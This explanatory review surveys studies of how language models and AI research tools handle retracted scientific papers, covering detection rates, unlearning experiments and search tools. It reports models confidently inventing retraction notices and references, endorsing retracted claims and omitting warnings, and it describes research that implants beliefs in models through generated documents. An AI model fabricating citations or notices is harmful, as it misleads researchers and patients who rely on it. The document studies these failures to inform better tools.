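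One advantage models have over authors is that a single change can reach everyone who uses them. RetractoBot had to send nearly 250,000 emails to people who might ignore them. A developer who makes a research tool check every reference before answering changes what all its users see, including those who have never heard of the paper. But if the check fails, all of those users may get the same wrong answer.

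## Whether language models recognise retracted papers

Language models answering from memory miss most retractions, even well-known ones. Researchers have tested this by giving models a paper's title and abstract, or a list of references, and checking whether the answers identified the papers as retracted. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the results depend partly on how the researchers asked the question.

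### Grading retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose papers whose problems a model was most likely to have learned about. They ranked more than 56,000 retracted or questioned papers by the attention each had received in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and kept the 217 of the top 250 that had usable abstracts. Journals had retracted 173 of these. Most of the others had a correction, an expression of concern or critical comments elsewhere.

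In September 2024 the team submitted each title and abstract 30 times to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without web search. They asked it to grade the research under the guidelines of the UK's national research assessment, with scores from one star to four ("world leading"). None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a related error, and 73% of the papers had an average score between three and four stars. The team also read the reports on the 27 lowest-scoring papers and found general complaints, such as a small sample or a lack of novelty. In five cases the model called the topic controversial.

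The training cut-off of October 2023 explains very little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious concerns after that date.

However, the prompt didn't ask about retraction. Mike Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team left the question out "because that's not what a user would do". That makes the test realistic, but it can't show whether the model lacked information about the retractions or had some and didn't use it. OpenAI has also released several generations of models since GPT-4o mini.

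### Agreeing with retracted claims

Thelwall and colleagues then asked the same model about the findings themselves. They extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might be sound. The 610 answers were as follows:

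| The model's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research, or supported by some studies | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not established as true | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

The first three rows add up to about two-thirds. The model called 12 of the 61 claims true all ten times. One claim it endorsed was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species was based on a single fossil, which turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

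The model was more careful about some health topics. It doubted or rejected five claims every time, and three of those were about Covid-19. Its developer may have trained it to be cautious about the disease, or its training data may have included many articles disputing these claims.

The cheetah claim is an unusually clear case, and most of the other claims could still be true. The study also didn't test claims from sound papers for comparison. If the model would have endorsed 90% of those, endorsing only two-thirds of the retracted claims would show some wariness of retracted findings. But if it would have endorsed two-thirds of any set of plausible scientific statements, the result is weak evidence of what it learned from the retracted papers.

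### Asking directly

In the 2026 study, Thelwall asked three open language models directly whether journals had retracted particular papers. Anyone can download these models and run them without an internet connection. The study used the 161 papers from the earlier collection that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cut-offs. Each prompt gave a paper's title and abstract, and also asked for the reason for the retraction and the text of the retraction notice.

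| Model | Retractions recognised | Retractions missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 retracted papers. If their correct answers had been independent, they would have had about one paper in common at most. There were another 125 papers that no model recognised. The models probably learned from overlapping text, in which some retractions were evidently more prominent than others.

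Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, its explanation was often wrong. Gemma's explanation for the retraction of a superconductivity paper was problems with reproducibility and fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, however, the paper misrepresented where its materials came from and how the team made its measurements and processed the data. Models also often gave the wrong journal, and almost always the wrong volume. A model can learn that a paper has a bad reputation without learning much about its retraction.

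To measure false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the three models together made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims, 40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma, and gave 48,977 correct answers. Nearly half of the full-text queries got no usable answer.

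Some of the false claims were elaborate. For one mathematics article, a model wrote an entire retraction notice from a journal that had never published the article, listing the works it had supposedly plagiarised. To check whether real mistakes might have prompted such claims, Thelwall asked the models to look for clear errors in the articles' methods. They reported errors in most of the articles, and Gemma did so for at least 97% of those in each journal. Because the models reported errors so often, those errors can't explain why they called only a few dozen articles retracted.

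### What a claim of retraction is worth

Even a false-alarm rate below 0.1% can matter, because retracted papers are also rare. Suppose these models check 100,000 papers, of which two in every 1,000 are retracted. That proportion is close to Sokolov's current yearly rate, and Chauhan assumes the same proportion for an AI system that cites broadly from the literature.

The 28 false alarms belong to all three models together, so the detection rate should also be pooled:

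- Detection rate: (29 + 25 + 19) ÷ (3 × 161) = 15.1%
- False-alarm rate: 28 ÷ (28 + 48,803) = 0.057%
- Retracted papers flagged: 200 × 15.1% = 30
- Sound papers flagged: 99,800 × 0.057% = 57
- Share of flags that are correct: 30 ÷ (30 + 57) = about 35%

So roughly two in three claims of retraction would be false. GPT OSS recognised the most retractions, but its flags might be less reliable. It raised 40 false alarms, which would mean about 117 for every 99,800 sound papers even if it gave a usable answer for all 34,070 full-text articles. At its detection rate of 18%, it would correctly flag 36 retracted papers, so only about 24% of its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it combines a detection rate from abstracts with false alarms from full texts.

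A flag is still worth following up, since it raises the chance that a paper is retracted from 0.2% to about 35%. An answer of "not retracted" offers almost no reassurance, because the models would miss 170 of the 200 retracted papers. The papers they passed would contain 1.7 retracted ones per 1,000, compared with 2 per 1,000 among all the papers.

These figures depend heavily on the collection of papers. If one paper in ten were retracted, as might happen in a field with a notorious fraud, about 97% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. But the error rates would probably change too. The 161 retracted papers were famous, and models may recognise a smaller share of obscure ones. The MDPI articles were mostly ordinary, and a model may raise more false alarms about papers that resemble retracted ones.

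### Papers by a notorious author

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test with much closer comparisons. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 references and asked which ones were retracted. Fifty were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's list of authors with the most retractions. Another 50 were his most cited unretracted papers. The other 32 were by different researchers called J. Boldt.

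On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by the namesakes. Boldt's name alone was therefore enough to make them flag a paper, sometimes even when it was by someone else with the same name. Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses based on the name too. But if the chatbots had relied only on the name, they would have flagged Boldt's retracted and unretracted papers equally often, so a detection rate well above 18% would mean they also had some information about the particular papers.

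Retraction Watch doesn't say which of the 21 chatbots could search the web, so the averages may mix answers from memory with answers based on a search. These averages can't be compared directly with the 12% to 18% for the offline models.

Its false alarms would make such a chatbot too unreliable for checking an ordinary reference list. If two in every 1,000 papers were retracted, and the chatbot detected 50% of them with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. That share is probably higher for papers by unrelated authors, because few of those authors share a surname with someone so notorious.

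The answers also changed over time. Three months after the first round in April, Metze and colleagues retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. For the first time, the chatbots described some papers as possibly retracted or "worth double-checking". Metze considers this useless in practice. Such hedging is less misleading than a confident wrong answer, but someone who has to look up the doubtful papers in the Retraction Watch Database might as well look up the whole list. The change may be due to chance, the new prompt or updates to the chatbots.

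### Why models miss widely reported retractions

A model's training data may contain little or nothing about most retractions. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the collection of scientific papers used in the Dolma corpus, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145, the collection had no mention of the retraction for 115 (79%). This directly measures the gap that the citation figures implied, but only in the scientific part of the corpus.

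The same explanation doesn't work well for Thelwall's 161 papers. News sites, blogs and Wikipedia had covered them heavily, and much of that coverage was probably about their retractions. The models very likely processed many texts about these retractions and still answered that the papers had not been retracted.

One possible reason is that models are poor at connecting facts with individual papers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave seven models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2021 and asked them to guess the journal. The models were right 24% to 57% of the time for about 1,000 of the most cited papers, and 1% to 6% of the time for about 1,000 uncited ones. Even GPT-4.1, the best of the seven, missed the journal of more than four in ten highly cited papers, although each paper had appeared with its journal in hundreds of reference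 lists.

A retraction notice usually identifies a paper by its title, journal and authors. News coverage may give none of these exactly and refer only to "a study" of some drug. If a model can't link an abstract to the journal that published it, it may also fail to link the abstract to a scandal covered in its training data. Thelwall suggests this is one reason models have difficulty associating retraction notices with the knowledge in the papers.

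The wording of the question probably also contributed. The prompt in the 2026 test told the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and many of them did. A typical explanation for a wrong answer was "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted", which is a reasonable reply if the instructions are taken literally. In the study of basic facts, models often left fields blank when asked to "report" the details but filled them in when asked to "guess". Asking them to guess whether a paper was retracted might reveal more knowledge, but would probably also produce more false alarms. The 12% to 18% therefore reflects only what the models revealed under this prompt, which may be less than they had learned.

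### When the retraction is in the prompt

A model can recognise a retraction it doesn't remember if the text it is given mentions one. Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, as NISO recommends. Given the full text, the three models recognised the retractions in eight of nine answers. In the other, DeepSeek wrongly stated that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

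The grading study produced similar evidence by accident. The team had submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These entries scored 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum, and the team excluded them from the results. The model treated them differently from the rest, but it may have done so only because it had no research to grade.

Even when a document is marked as retracted, however, a model may not mention it if the user asks about something else. Tay tested this in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* by uploading a retracted paper to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's own documents. Asked for a summary, o3 and Gemini gave no warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. o3 could have checked the paper's status online,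 but didn't. NotebookLM did no better, and Tay found that the stamp often had no effect unless the user asked whether the paper was retracted. This was an informal test with one paper, but many people use these tools to summarise saved PDFs.

Clear labels help models when a question depends on a text's status. Gracia tested five models on 59 errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. When the models saw the original and corrected passages without labels, they chose the version in force 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The result shows that the larger models could use information about a text's status once they had it, although the labels made the task easy and legal corrections aren't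 retractions.

A model that notices a retraction must also work out whether other evidence still supports the finding. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this with puzzles in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In one puzzle, ten open models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. If B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws B's priority.

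All the models chose correctly at first. When their choice was still right after the withdrawal, they kept it only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal meant that a different candidate should win, they chose correctly 93.1% of the time. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Two of the three other sets of problems showed the same tendency to give up a conclusion along with one of its supports. The third, about keeping track of events, showed only the reverse tendency.

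If models treat scientific evidence this way, a model that learns a trial was retracted might tell a patient that the treatment doesn't work, even though several sound trials show that it does. Park and colleagues used short puzzles and fairly small models, so their percentages don't apply to medical questions. But a test of how well AI systems handle retractions should include findings from retracted papers that other evidence still supports. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything a retracted paper claimed.

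### Newer models

There is little evidence about the latest models. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) found that ChatGPT 5, the best of nine free tools, handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. Several of the tools search the literature, so the results don't measure memory alone.

McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, give two examples from October 2026. They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink that its journal had retracted in 2017. They also asked for an article on how a protein called TIGIT regulates the immune response, and it recommended a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. They don't say which version of ChatGPT they used or whether it searched the web. Two examples are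 enough to show that the problem still occurs, but not to estimate how often.

Larger models will probably recognise more retractions from memory. GPT-4.1 correctly named the journals of 57% of highly cited papers, against 33% for GPT-4o mini. The absolute gain was much smaller for uncited papers (6.4% against 2.7%), so progress on famous retractions may not extend to obscure ones. The direct question that Thelwall asked the three open models would be easy to repeat with current models, with search turned off.

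### How the first three predictions compare

The results fit the prediction that models learn retracted claims better than they learn that the papers were retracted. GPT-4o mini agreed with about two-thirds of the claims, while the three open models recognised at most 18% of the retractions in an overlapping set of papers. But the two results come from different models, and a model may agree with a claim because it is plausible, without having learned it in training.

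The tests provide less evidence on whether models recognise famous retractions more often than obscure ones, because most of the papers tested were famous. The 14 papers that all three open models recognised might be the ones whose retractions got the most coverage, but Thelwall didn't report whether they were. In the grading study, papers with more attention didn't score significantly lower (correlation −0.06). That is weak evidence against the prediction at best, since grades are a poor measure of recognition and famous papers may look like better research. The journal-guessing results indirectly support the prediction.

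Models miss even famous retractions more often than predicted. A shortage of text about these retractions can't be the main reason, so adding more notices to a training corpus might achieve little unless models also learn to connect the notices with the papers.

None of the tests directly checked the prediction about the training cut-off, because nearly all the papers in Thelwall's two studies were retracted or openly questioned before the cut-off. Such a check would also have to rule out guessing, and the false alarms about Boldt's unretracted papers suggest that models do guess.

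## Whether a retracted claim can be removed from a trained model

A developer could try to keep retracted claims out of a model by filtering the corpus before training, or remove them later by retraining the model without the retracted papers. Another option is unlearning, which means training the finished model further to remove particular knowledge. No published method removes a scientific claim cleanly, and for most retracted papers, a model that can report the retraction would be more useful than one with the claim removed.

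### What each option costs

Filtering takes much less computation than training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept text about dangerous biology out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their software found documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, and a small classifier could then check them. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The filtered models knew much less about the topic, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

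Retraining costs far more. The developers of *Olmo 3* needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100s for their 32-billion-parameter model, or $2.75 million at the same price. They don't give a total for the seven-billion version, but they trained it on 5.93 trillion tokens at 7,700 tokens per second on each chip:

5.93 trillion ÷ 7,700 = 770 million seconds, or about 214,000 chip-hours

That is about $430,000 for the main stage of training alone. Journals retract thousands of papers a year, so retraining after each retraction would be far too expensive. But developers train new models regularly, and each time they can leave out the papers retracted since the last one.

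Unlearning is the cheapest way to change an existing model. Paul and colleagues did it on a single chip and spent $36.57 generating their test material with GPT-5.

| Option | Cost | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the corpus | Under 1% of training computation in O'Brien's test | Papers retracted before training | Later retractions, and the claim in other papers |
| Retrain | About $430,000 to $2.75 million for Olmo 3 | Papers retracted since the last training | The claim in other papers |
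| Unlearn | One chip for a small model | Claims the developer writes questions about | Often the same claim in other words |

### Why deleting the paper leaves the claim

The simplest filter compares the corpus with the Retraction Watch Database and deletes the matches. Gracia matched papers in peS2o by title and year, using only unique titles of at least 30 characters. In a first check, 25 of 30 matches were correct. In a larger check, 145 of 150 were correct, so about one deletion in 30 would remove the wrong paper.

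Even perfect matching would leave the claim in the papers that cite the retracted one. Those papers are hard to find within the corpus, because only three of the 3,001 peS2o papers that Gracia checked still had a reference section. A developer could look them up in an outside index, but would still miss papers that cite them without citing the retracted paper itself.

Texts that differ in wording can still reinforce each other in a model's memory. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in a model's training text and measured how well a test could detect that the model had seen them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.59 when the model had seen one copy of a sequence, and 0.68 when it had seen ten altered copies with about a third of the tokens replaced. These scores measure memory for exact wording. A claim should survive rewording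 even better, because a model can learn it from a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the original.

A filter could instead look for the claim itself, as O'Brien and colleagues looked for a topic. This is harder for a retracted claim, which uses the same words as sound research on the same question, than for dangerous biology, which has a fairly distinctive vocabulary. A keyword filter for omega-3 and lung disease would also delete the retraction notice, criticism of the claim and any good trials. The strictest version of O'Brien's filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. A language model could check whether each document asserts the claim, which might be affordable for a short list of dangerous claims.

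Deleting every retracted paper would also remove sound findings. The notices listed plagiarism as a reason for 11% of Gracia's matches, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Removing a copied paper does little harm if the original stays, but filtering out its claim everywhere would delete a finding that may well be true.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with two sets of questions. The answers in the first set, the forget set, state the claim to be removed. The second set, the retain set, covers things the model should still know. Training then lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set and keeps the answers in the retain set likely. In the notation of Paul and colleagues, slightly simplified, it makes this quantity as small as possible:

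average log p(answer) over the forget set − λ × average log p(answer) over the retain set

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and λ is the weight given to preserving other knowledge. Without the second part, a model could reach the goal by answering everything with nonsense.

Gradient difference does this directly. At each step it works out which small changes to the parameters would increase the model's error on each set. It moves towards more error on the forget set and away from more error on the retain set:

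new parameters = old parameters + η × w₁ × (gradient of forget error) − η × w₂ × (gradient of retain error)

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, η is the step size, and w₁ and w₂ weight the two aims.

The first half of this, known as gradient ascent, has no natural stopping point. The logarithm of a probability can fall forever, so training keeps pushing even after the answer has become extremely unlikely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that when gradient ascent is used alone, the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero. It proposed a method, NPO, that eases off as it succeeds. NPO compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model, and minimises:

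(2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + (p now ÷ p original)^β)

When p now is far below p original, this is close to zero and there is little left to gain. With β = 0.3, the value Paul and colleagues used, the push on an answer's log-probability weakens as follows:

| Answer's probability compared with the original | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.40 |
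| One ten-thousandth | 1 | 0.12 |

NPO by itself doesn't protect other knowledge, so Paul and colleagues also tested a version that includes the retain set.

### The SciUnlearn benchmark

Paul and colleagues built the SciUnlearn benchmark to test whether unlearning removes a claim or only the answers to particular questions. It has 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers, and 141 from 91 papers retracted after 2024. GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions per claim, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, filling in a blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The team divided each claim's questions into two sets, trained a model to forget one set, and tested it on both. If unlearning removes the claim, scores should fall on both sets.

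Because the team used Olmo 3 to screen the questions, the high starting scores don't show how many retracted claims models know.

These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, before and after unlearning. The NPO rows use the version with a retain set, and MMLU is a general knowledge test:

| Model, method and set trained on | Trained questions | Other questions, same claims | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
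|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, gradient difference, set 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Olmo 3, gradient difference, set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Olmo 3, NPO, set 1 | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 87.3 → 68.8 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
| Olmo 3, NPO, set 2 | 84.6 → 83.1 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 87.2 | 58.8 → 58.4 |
| Llama 3, gradient difference, set 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
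| Llama 3, gradient difference, set 2 | 76.2 → 59.2 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 83.7 → 87.0 | 64.8 → 63.4 |
| Llama 3, NPO, set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3, NPO, set 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress answers to the particular questions used in training and leave the underlying claim in place. Their clearest support is in the first row, where Olmo 3's score fell by 43 percentage points on the trained questions but by only six on the others.

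### Testing that conclusion

The second row fits the conclusion less well. When the team trained Olmo 3 on the second set, its score on the untrained questions fell by 33 points, nearly as much as on the trained ones. This was probably general damage more than removal of the claims, because the score for claims from cited papers also fell, by 19 points. The team's listed settings gave preserving other knowledge three times the weight of forgetting in the first run, but only 1.25 times in the second. Some answers may also have changed only in wording, since the score on the untrained questions fell by just 12 points on a looser measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

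The increase in the model's loss after unlearning, a more sensitive measure, supports the team's reading in both directions. Loss goes up as the correct answer becomes less probable. After training on the first set, it rose by 3.53 on the trained questions and 0.15 on the others. After training on the second, it rose by 4.68 and 0.33, respectively.

Paul and colleagues suggest that forgetting was limited partly because they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. (Their text and table disagree about whether the runs on retracted papers used it.) But gradient difference did no better when they changed all the parameters in runs on the computer science claims. The figure for the trained questions fell from 94.2% to 55.6%, while the figure for the other questions fell only from 89.2% to 87.1%.

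The true-or-false questions may make forgetting look more limited than it is. For the sample claim the team prints, one question states the claim and the other contradicts it, so the correct answers are "True" and "False". If such pairs were split between the two sets, a model that had only learned to answer "False" would fail one set and pass the other, whatever it knew about the claim. The computer science results look much like this. After gradient difference on the first set, Olmo 3 got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, and none of the 101 in the other set.

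The multiple-choice questions are harder to fail in this way, and Olmo 3 still answered 117 of the 138 trained ones correctly. This is good evidence that much of the knowledge survived even where the training targeted it directly.

Only NPO on Llama 3 clearly lowered scores on both sets, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 points in one run and eight in the other. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%, and the larger fall removed about a third of what the model scored above chance. The same method also lowered scores on both sets for the medical claims, again with a large loss on MMLU.

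Llama 3's lowest scores are also too low to be explained by guessing. Guessing would score about 36% if the four formats are about as common as in the computer science set and the assertion questions have four possible answers. A score of 1.8% means the model was systematically choosing wrong answers or not giving usable ones. The team's printed examples from computer science show the first problem, with the unlearned models answering "False" when given a true statement from a paper.

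There is one hint that unlearning works better on obscure claims. Among the computer science papers, those whose questions the model failed in both sets tended to have fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that a widely discussed claim is more deeply rooted in the model. If so, unlearning would work worst on famous retracted claims, which models are most likely to know.

### What a successful removal should leave behind

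A model that contradicts a retracted claim has learned the wrong lesson, since a retraction doesn't show that the claim is false. A more reasonable goal is for the model to answer as if it had never seen the paper. SciUnlearn can't show how close a method comes, because it has no comparison model trained without the retracted papers. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, made such a comparison possible by adding the false information themselves. They tested Llama 3 on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, trained it on invented passages containing errors about them, and then applied unlearning to those passages:

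| Stage | Correct answers in one version of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% |
| After training on the errors | 45.7% |
| After gradient ascent | 35.3% |
| After NPO | 63.4% |

Gradient ascent usually replaced one wrong answer with another. Negative preference optimization (NPO) restored most of the original answers without access to the correct facts. But it mostly failed when the original model had known little about that kind of fact, and no method worked after a broader corruption that put the famous names into unrelated texts.

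Retracted claims are harder to remove. Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model at the end of its training and knew exactly which passages caused the damage. A retracted claim usually enters during the main training, from many sources. Often there is no earlier correct answer to restore, as with omega-3 and COPD, where the corrected model should express uncertainty.

Even perfect ignorance has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. A model that had never learned about the omega-3 trial might likewise rely on an unmarked PDF of it:

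| Situation | Model that doesn't know the claim | Model that has learned the opposite | Model that knows about the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks whether omega-3 helps with COPD | Answers from other evidence | Wrongly presents the benefit as disproved | Answers from other evidence and can mention the retracted trial |
| A student asks about the trial | Can't help | May call its result false | Explains that the journal retracted it over falsified data |
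| A search returns an unmarked copy | May rely on it | May reject the finding for no good reason | Can warn the user |

Removing information from a model makes sense for instructions that are dangerous in themselves. For most retracted science, a model is more useful if it can report that someone made the claim and that the journal withdrew it. Thelwall found that models mostly can't do this today.

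### Teaching a model the correction

Developers could add the missing knowledge instead of removing the claim. *Believe It or Not* compared three ways of giving a model a new fact. Stating the fact in the prompt changed the model's answers, but the change didn't last when another model argued against it. Editing the parameters linked to the fact worked poorly throughout. Training on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true often produced a belief that held up in debate and carried over to related tasks, although beliefs that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile.

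This is encouraging for retractions, because "the journal retracted this trial in 2008" doesn't contradict any basic facts. But the experiments implanted false facts, whereas teaching a model about a retraction means linking a new fact to a claim it may already treat as true. The old claim might also resurface. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) found that specially designed prompts could recover facts that editing had supposedly replaced.

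The method would also be hard to apply to every retraction. At 40,000 documents per paper, covering 60,000 retracted papers would take 2.4 billion documents. O'Brien and colleagues report problems with using generated documents at scale in their own work. Such training can also make a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong, though mixing in ordinary web text reduces this. For now, this training is most realistic for the few hundred retracted claims that could do the most harm.

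Updating a model can also damage what it already knows. *ScienceMeter* (2025) tested five ways of updating models with new papers in ten fields. The best scores were 85.9% for preserving existing knowledge and 71.7% for acquiring new knowledge.

A model that knows about a retraction can still wrongly abandon a conclusion that other evidence supports, as models often did in puzzles by Park and colleagues. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence made them only 3.2 percentage points better, on average, at keeping such conclusions. Training on examples of withdrawn evidence helped much more on the same kind of problem, but only modestly on other kinds.

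## What happens when AI tools search and summarise the literature

An AI tool that searches for papers before it answers can also look up whether journals have retracted them. This should give it a big advantage over models without search, which Thelwall found recognised at most 18% of well-known retractions. But most of the search tools that researchers and journalists have tested cited retracted papers without a warning. Missing or unused retraction data seems to be a major cause, and developers can fix that without retraining a model.

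### Where the warning gets lost

Suppose a user asks whether omega-3 helps people with COPD, and the tool's index contains the falsified trial that *Chest* retracted in 2008. A typical tool goes through six steps to produce an answer. It could check for a retraction at any of them:

| Step | What the tool does | How it could catch the retraction | How it can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into search terms | Also search for retraction notices | The question doesn't mention retraction |
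| Retrieval | Fetches matching records from an index | Compare each record with the Retraction Watch Database | The index is out of date or has no flag |
| Ranking | Puts the best matches first | Move retracted papers down, or drop them | Other signals, such as many citations, push the paper back up |
| Reading | Gives the model abstracts or full texts | Put each paper's status next to its text | The stored copy has no mark, or the model never receives the status |
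| Writing | Has the model compose an answer | Require a warning beside any retracted paper | The model leaves the warning out |
| Citing | Attaches the references | Look up every identifier again | The reference shows the original title |

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, saw several of these failures in mid-2025 when testing AI tools on two retracted papers from 2020. One was a famous paper on mentorship in science, which critics had discussed in blogs and journal articles. A reader spotted an analytical error in the other, and its journal retracted it in 2021 with little publicity.

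A tool called Undermind missed the famous retraction but caught the lesser-known one. Tay traced the difference to Undermind's records, where only the lesser-known paper had "RETRACTED" in its title. Ai2 ScholarQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper but summarised the lesser-known one without a warning. Tay suspects that it was relying on other articles' descriptions of the papers. That method can't catch most retractions, because most articles that cite a retracted paper don't mention its retraction.

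Scite's ordinary search marked the famous paper as retracted, but its AI assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. This fits the prediction that access to retraction data helps only if the system uses it when writing an answer.

An AI tool reading a retracted paper can miss the retraction even when the user asks about it directly. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test of SciSpace, another research tool, which offered what appeared to be the original PDF of a retracted paper, with no retraction watermark. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The chatbot was answering only from the article's text, which was written before the retraction.

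Some tools avoid the problem by excluding retracted papers. In Tay's test, Scopus AI left the famous paper out of its results without comment. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* recommends that research tools exclude or clearly flag retracted papers by default. For general chatbots, it recommends flagging over exclusion, because users may have historical reasons to ask about a retracted paper. Flagging is probably better for research tools too. A student who has already read the omega-3 trial won't learn that it was retracted from a tool that silently omits it, and may assume that the search missed it.

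### How often tools cite retracted papers

The clearest comparison of search tools comes from MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). In June 2025 its reporters asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. None of the tools mentioned a retraction:

| Tool | Retracted papers cited, out of 21 | The maker's reply |
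|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | It had lacked good retraction data and has since added several sources |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It doesn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
| Perplexity | 11 | It doesn't claim to be completely accurate |
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that OpenAlex flags, and is still gathering other sources |

When the reporters repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers. It had since added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. Other changes to the tool could have contributed, but better data is the obvious explanation for such a large drop in two months.

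The 21 papers came from a study in which Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee had put similar questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, however, reports that the same study found unacknowledged retracted research for more than 70% of prompts. MIT Technology Review interviewed Gu, so its count is probably the better one.

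Gu also worked on a larger study. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted research articles on stem cells and turned each conclusion into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain treatment may help with a brain tumour. They put the questions to three chatbots:

| Chatbot | Answers using a retracted article | Answers mentioning the retraction | Answers with invented references |
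|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

(The text of the study also gives 47 for ChatGPT's warnings and 53 for Grok's use of retracted articles. The 53 must be a mistake, because Grok and ChatGPT had 59 articles in common.)

Chauhan cites this study as showing that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 articles. That is the number used by at least one of them:

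74 + 69 − 59 = 84

DeepSeek's one retracted article was also among ChatGPT's 74, and no single chatbot used 84. A chatbot can reasonably name a retracted study when a user asks which study reached a conclusion, as long as it mentions the retraction. By that standard, ChatGPT failed in about 28 of its 74 cases and Grok in 37 of its 69. DeepSeek used only one retracted article because it invented references instead.

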